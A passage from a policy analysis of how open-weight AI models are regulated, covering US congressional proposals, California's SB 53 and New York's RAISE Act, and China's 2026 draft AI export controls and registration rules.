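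Distrust of the supplier's country is most justified when it concerns training. Running Qwen on American servers protects customers' data, but does not reveal whether the developer, on its own or under government pressure, trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances. The insecure code is the committees' most relevant evidence, although it does not show intent. It might be an unplanned side effect of training the model to censor sensitive subjects, though the code would be just as insecure for programmers.

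Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the most important of the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want the government to systematically evaluate Chinese models and bar them from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies could obtain narrow waivers from the ban on federal use.

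These measures are fairly well aimed. They would not ban Chinese models from ordinary business, and they mostly bind organisations that are likely to obey. A bill of materials would have revealed Cursor's use of a Moonshot model, which an outside developer had to discover. The bar on Chinese models in critical infrastructure is more doubtful, because a power company under attack might have to fall back on one, as Hugging Face did in July. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese or American. If any amount of Chinese training makes a model Chinese, the bar could cover a great many products sold by American firms.

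None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, predicted that companies would "as always" ignore security for a lower initial price. If he is right, the American initiative matters more than the warnings, because companies will switch models when a comparable American one costs about the same. The committees' first group of recommendations is about building such a model. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to support low-cost American models.

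### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering several proposals with competing aims. One bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill resembles the House committees' approach but relies on persuasion.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan says such oversight belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". The bill would address the secrecy better than Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which, if successful, would release some documents but leave the NSA in charge.

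Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body would give companies considerable say over safety reviews. FINRA publishes its rules, so a similar body could well be more open than the present framework. But the largest labs would probably dominate it unless small and open-weight developers had seats.

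A bipartisan discussion draft from early June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws already bind developers or soon will. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

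SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Releasing a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as launching an app. But the law avoids demands that an open-weight developer could not meet. It requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it does not require them to control copies after publication, which the California bill vetoed in 2024 would have done. A downstream developer that fine-tunes a frontier model is not covered unless its own computing use meets the law's threshold.

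New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As first passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have kept some model weights private. Amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

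Both laws are meant to make developers accountable while leaving them to decide what to publish. A large company could report that its model was dangerous, explain why it considered the risk acceptable under its own framework, and then publish the weights. The high compute threshold excludes many capable open models, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and DeepSeek's V3.

### Two equally capable models

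Suppose an American company finishes a closed model and a Chinese company finishes an open-weight one, both as good at hacking as the best available models. The two models would go through very different checks before Americans used them.

| Stage | Closed American model | Open-weight Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Voluntary federal review for up to 30 days, then early use by trusted partners | No American review |
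| At release | Public safety information under state law, if the model used enough computing | The same duties on paper, but hard to enforce against a developer with no business in the country |
| In everyday use | The developer's refusals, monitoring and account bans | Whatever safeguards the hosting company or user keeps or adds |
| When a federal agency buys it | Normal purchasing rules | The same, plus any agency restrictions; the House committees want a general bar |
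| After someone finds a danger | The developer can correct or withdraw it, and the government has shown that it can force a withdrawal | CAISI can publish a warning and hosting sites can delete copies, but other copies remain |

Even a trade blacklist adds little to the right-hand column. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Zhipu since January 2025, restricts what Americans may export to the company but does not stop them from downloading GLM-5.3.

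The administration could defend this difference on practical grounds. It can review only models that developers hand over, and Moonshot or Zhipu has little reason to give the NSA a month with an unreleased model. If it reviewed only American open models, it would slow the developers it wants to see compete with the Chinese ones. These are reasonable arguments against a one-sided review, but they leave the risks of the Chinese model unaddressed. CAISI could at least test such models as soon as they appear, with their refusals removed, and publish the results quickly enough for buyers to use them.

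Until then, the main check on the Chinese model is the American company that builds it into a product. DoorDash could tell Congress which model families it used and how long they would take to replace, but a business that bought Cursor could not have given the same information because it did not know that the product contained a Moonshot model.

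## China: open release encouraged, limits under discussion

Americans can download models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 because the Chinese government lets their developers publish them. It could stop these releases by legal or other means, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Although it censors the internet and closely supervises its technology companies, it tolerates releases that cannot be withdrawn because it gains a good deal from them and they have so far done little to weaken its control at home.

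### Openness and control in official texts

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". The wording echoes Xi Jinping's 2014 statement that each depends on the other. Mandarin generally uses one word for both security and safety, so the phrase can cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a threat to Communist Party rule. It is part of a binding regulation but does not rank the two aims, so an official could cite it to justify either publishing a model's weights or forbidding their publication.

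Xi asked for both again in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3. He called for openness and urged his audience to encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. He also called for more awareness of risk, for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control.

Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims, and disagrees with some observers who concluded from the passage on openness that China had committed itself to open weights. Xi's phrase about open source also appears in China's 2017 AI plan, where it referred to shared technology in general, since large language models did not exist yet. The speech is guidance that ministries and companies will take seriously, but it gives nobody a legal right to publish a model.

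### What the state gains from open weights

Chinese developers are short of computing power, partly because of American chip controls. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. The two-year gap probably describes the hardware better than the models, since American and British government testers found the best Chinese open models only months behind. Spending also differs widely, with the four biggest American technology firms putting at least $350 billion into AI in 2025 and the biggest Chinese ones less than $40 billion in total.

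Cheung and Wang argue that open release makes up for some of this, because developers around the world improve the models. But outsiders can do less for a model than for a software project, so this benefit is probably modest. A better argument is that a company with few chips has to divide them between serving customers and training its next model. Foreigners who run its current model on their own machines don't use any of the company's chips, which leaves more for training.

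Open weights also help Chinese chip makers, which can adapt their products to a popular model without a deal with its developer. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly reducing the advantage of CUDA, the Nvidia software many AI developers depend on, although matching one Nvidia chip still takes four of Huawei's. DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights privately, so publishing them probably matters more to smaller chip makers.

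Government offices, banks and the military want models they can run offline on sensitive data. Even a Chinese closed model would not be enough, because its owner could cut off the service. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that at least 72 local government agencies had installed their own versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. This need explains why officials want Chinese institutions to have the weights, but not why everyone else should have them, since a developer could license its weights to a ministry without publishing them.

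The case for publishing models worldwide rests more on influence. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, predicts that countries which accept free Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". But a company can run Qwen on American servers and ignore Chinese norms, as Airbnb does. The influence is likely to be stronger where a Chinese firm also supplies the computers. Huawei, for instance, sells cloud services with DeepSeek's models in South Africa.

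### Why the risk has seemed acceptable

Webster thinks officials are unlikely to worry much about open models helping dissidents get around censorship. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China must use platforms that check identities and monitor messages, whichever model wrote the text. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The government can therefore allow the weights to be released and still control the services through which most citizens use them.

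Misuse for hacking is a more serious concern. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the most advanced weights changes little, because most people lack the computers to use them on a dangerous scale and the United States already has stronger models. The South Korean bank breaches weaken this argument, since the attacker did most of the hacking with one of DeepSeek's cheaper models. But the victims were not Chinese. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could well persuade Beijing to restrict releases, but wrote in August that this had evidently not happened yet.

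Webster infers from the government's inaction that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that anyone had tested the models before officials reached that view.

### Why the companies publish

The state encourages open release, but companies mostly choose it for their own reasons. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company changed its mind about closed models after DeepSeek released R1. Zhipu saw that an open model could make it famous and bring in customers for its paid services. It also needed to win trust, and Li said a Chinese company that offered Americans only a hosted service would fail because "people just don't accept your API" (programming interface).

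The companies' different choices also suggest that Beijing is not simply giving orders. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Chinese media reported a dispute there between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted revenue from hosted access. Baidu, whose chief executive used to praise closed models, published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 but kept the later ERNIE 5.0 closed.

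DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the state helped mainly by educating engineers, funding research and building computing infrastructure. One policy document also encouraged universities to count open-source work when judging academic performance.

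### Chen Bing's three tiers

Several Chinese legal scholars want the rules to depend on what a developer publishes. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Chen's categories are broad, so the examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Technology | Control | Possible example |
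|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files information with a regulator | A small Qwen model |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and substantive export controls | Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 |
| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or only a limited one under strict control | A model trained on military data |

The scheme resembles the Western proposals for tiered access, but "strategic" and "core" can describe a model's value to China as well as its danger to others. A model that excels at chip design might go in the top tier even if it were useless to criminals.

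Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Read literally, the vulnerability condition would have kept GLM-5.3 and most other good programming models closed.

Neither proposal is law, and a discussion at a court's roundtable is not a ruling. The best-known draft of a general AI law, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, is also a proposal by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wrote it on their own initiative. But by late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

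### From private meetings to draft export controls

Meanwhile, the Commerce Ministry led closed-door talks on limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that officials also raised treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. In late July, the ministry was still consulting AI and chip firms, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

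The resulting proposal was milder than the strictest option. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The Commerce Ministry invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026).

The core technology of a large model would be restricted, meaning that its export needs a licence, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

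- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

K3 qualifies on size alone, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese magazine South Wind Window notes that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking can therefore cover an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold like the European one would miss. But the ranking is harder to apply before release, because outsiders have usually not yet tested the model and its rank depends on the developer's own results.

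The draft would also restrict exporting models trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would prohibit exporting high-performance AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. It would also prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but would only restrict exporting technology that uses AI to help search for software flaws.

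These rules are still a draft, but the announcement also created a temporary duty that applied at once. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. The different texts therefore have very different force:

| Status | Texts |
|---|---|
| Binding | The 2023 rules for generative AI services; the export list as last revised in July 2025, available in English as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025); the temporary registration duty |
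| Official guidance | Xi's speech; national AI plans; the Commerce Ministry's explanation of its draft |
| Official proposal | The October additions to the export list |
| Scholars' proposals | Chen's tiers; Huang's negative list; the Model Law |

### What the exemption means for an unreleased model

The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Foreigners who have downloaded K3 can keep using it without Beijing's permission. But a developer cannot rely on this exemption to publish a model that is not yet public.

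The ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would instead qualify for "automatic" licences, under which a company can generally export as soon as it reports. Publishing a restricted model for the first time would therefore count as an export, though an easily licensed one. The exemption would apply once the weights were public.

Suppose a Chinese company had built Plover, the medical and security model from the earlier example, with 2.5 trillion parameters.

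| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use Plover through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs unpublished weights on its own cloud abroad | An export, for which an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs unpublished weights at a foreign hospital | An export that normally needs an ordinary licence |
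| Does nothing while the hospital downloads published weights | Outside the controls |
| Offers any of the weights abroad after training Plover on core data | Prohibited |

So it would be easier to publish Plover for anyone in the world to use than to give it to a single foreign hospital. American export rules have a similar oddity, except that an American company does not have to report before publishing.

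The exemption also covers only what is public. Moonshot has published K3's weights, but the controls could still apply to any training methods it has kept secret. This matters when a foreign company wants to buy the developer. South Wind Window traces the new controls partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent.

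The temporary registration already affects unreleased models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed it within about a week of the announcement. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). The founder of an AI start-up told the news agency that smaller firms previously had to guess what the rules allowed, so they were often cautious.

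To register, the company mainly has to name itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price; there is no safety test. Some of these questions hardly fit an open release, which has no price and an unknown number of recipients. But the ministry does learn about a planned release while the developer still holds the only copy. The American government has no regular way to learn about open models that early.

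An automatic licence would probably not help with a prohibited technology. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, as saying that companies may not export prohibited technology but can apply for a licence to export restricted technology. Officials could block the release of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 if they decided it was a technology for generating malicious code, but publication would be almost automatic if they classed it as a tool for finding flaws.

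### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The draft promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need Chinese technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making. China launched the Shanghai-based organization in July with 29 founding members. Its stated purpose is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries.

Cheung and Wang compare the new organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade ago to lend money for development. The new organization mainly offers access to models. Members can already download Chinese open models, whereas a loan takes years to negotiate. This access benefits governments that cannot afford to train a model or do not want to depend on an American company. It also gives China a group of countries with a reason to oppose international limits on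 open release.

However, non-members can download the same weights, so published models are little reason to join. Membership would become more valuable if China started restricting its best models and made exceptions for members. The promise of easier exports may be a sign of such an arrangement, although the ministry has not said that members would get models unavailable to others.

Free weights also leave a poor country to pay for computers and engineers. If a member runs Qwen on a Chinese company's cloud, that company can still cut off the service. Chinese scholars warn their own government about this kind of dependence. The organization is less than five months old, and most of the evidence about it is promises.

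### Official purposes and foreign readings

The Commerce Ministry describes the new controls as a routine update that targets no country. It says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, while encouraging open source and cooperation. The list of technologies partly supports this account. A ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code is a plausible safety measure, and the ministry has revised the list several times since 2001. The treatment of open source and the quick registrations also support the claim that Beijing does not mean to cut off open source and cooperation.

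Foreign commentators focus more on China's power and its rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the trade expert Wendy Cutler saw the draft, which came only weeks after Xi's visit to the United States, as a sign that the two countries' trade truce was fragile.

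Chinese state media provide some of the best evidence for this view. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. In its commentary, Yuyuan Tantian looks forward to "targeted interception" of technology transfers that threaten national security, and to more Chinese influence over international rules. The October list also covers 12 solar technologies, including large-scale polysilicon production. The ministry cites their use in defence and spaceflight, but China is at least as likely to be protecting an industry it leads.

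The design of the AI controls fits that motive better than a fear of misuse. The draft is stricter about private transfers, through which a foreign competitor could acquire unpublished Chinese know-how, than about open release. A government worried mainly about misuse would be strictest about open release. Apart from the provisions on hacking tools, the draft also mostly selects models by their size, rank or training data, rather than by whether they could help someone make a weapon.

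Yuyuan Tantian gives a different reason for not restricting open models. Testing a model costs much less than training one, so open weights let many more researchers and governments check for dangers and build safety tools. Western supporters of open release make the same argument, but these tests happen after the weights are released, so they can't prevent the release.

Official support for open models could also end quickly. Meinhardt and colleagues point to the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020, and think a major AI accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open weights. Until October, officials who wanted to stop a particular release might have learned of it from the developer's announcement. Registration should now give them earlier notice, but they will need to test the model, or make the developer test it, to find out whether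 it is dangerous.
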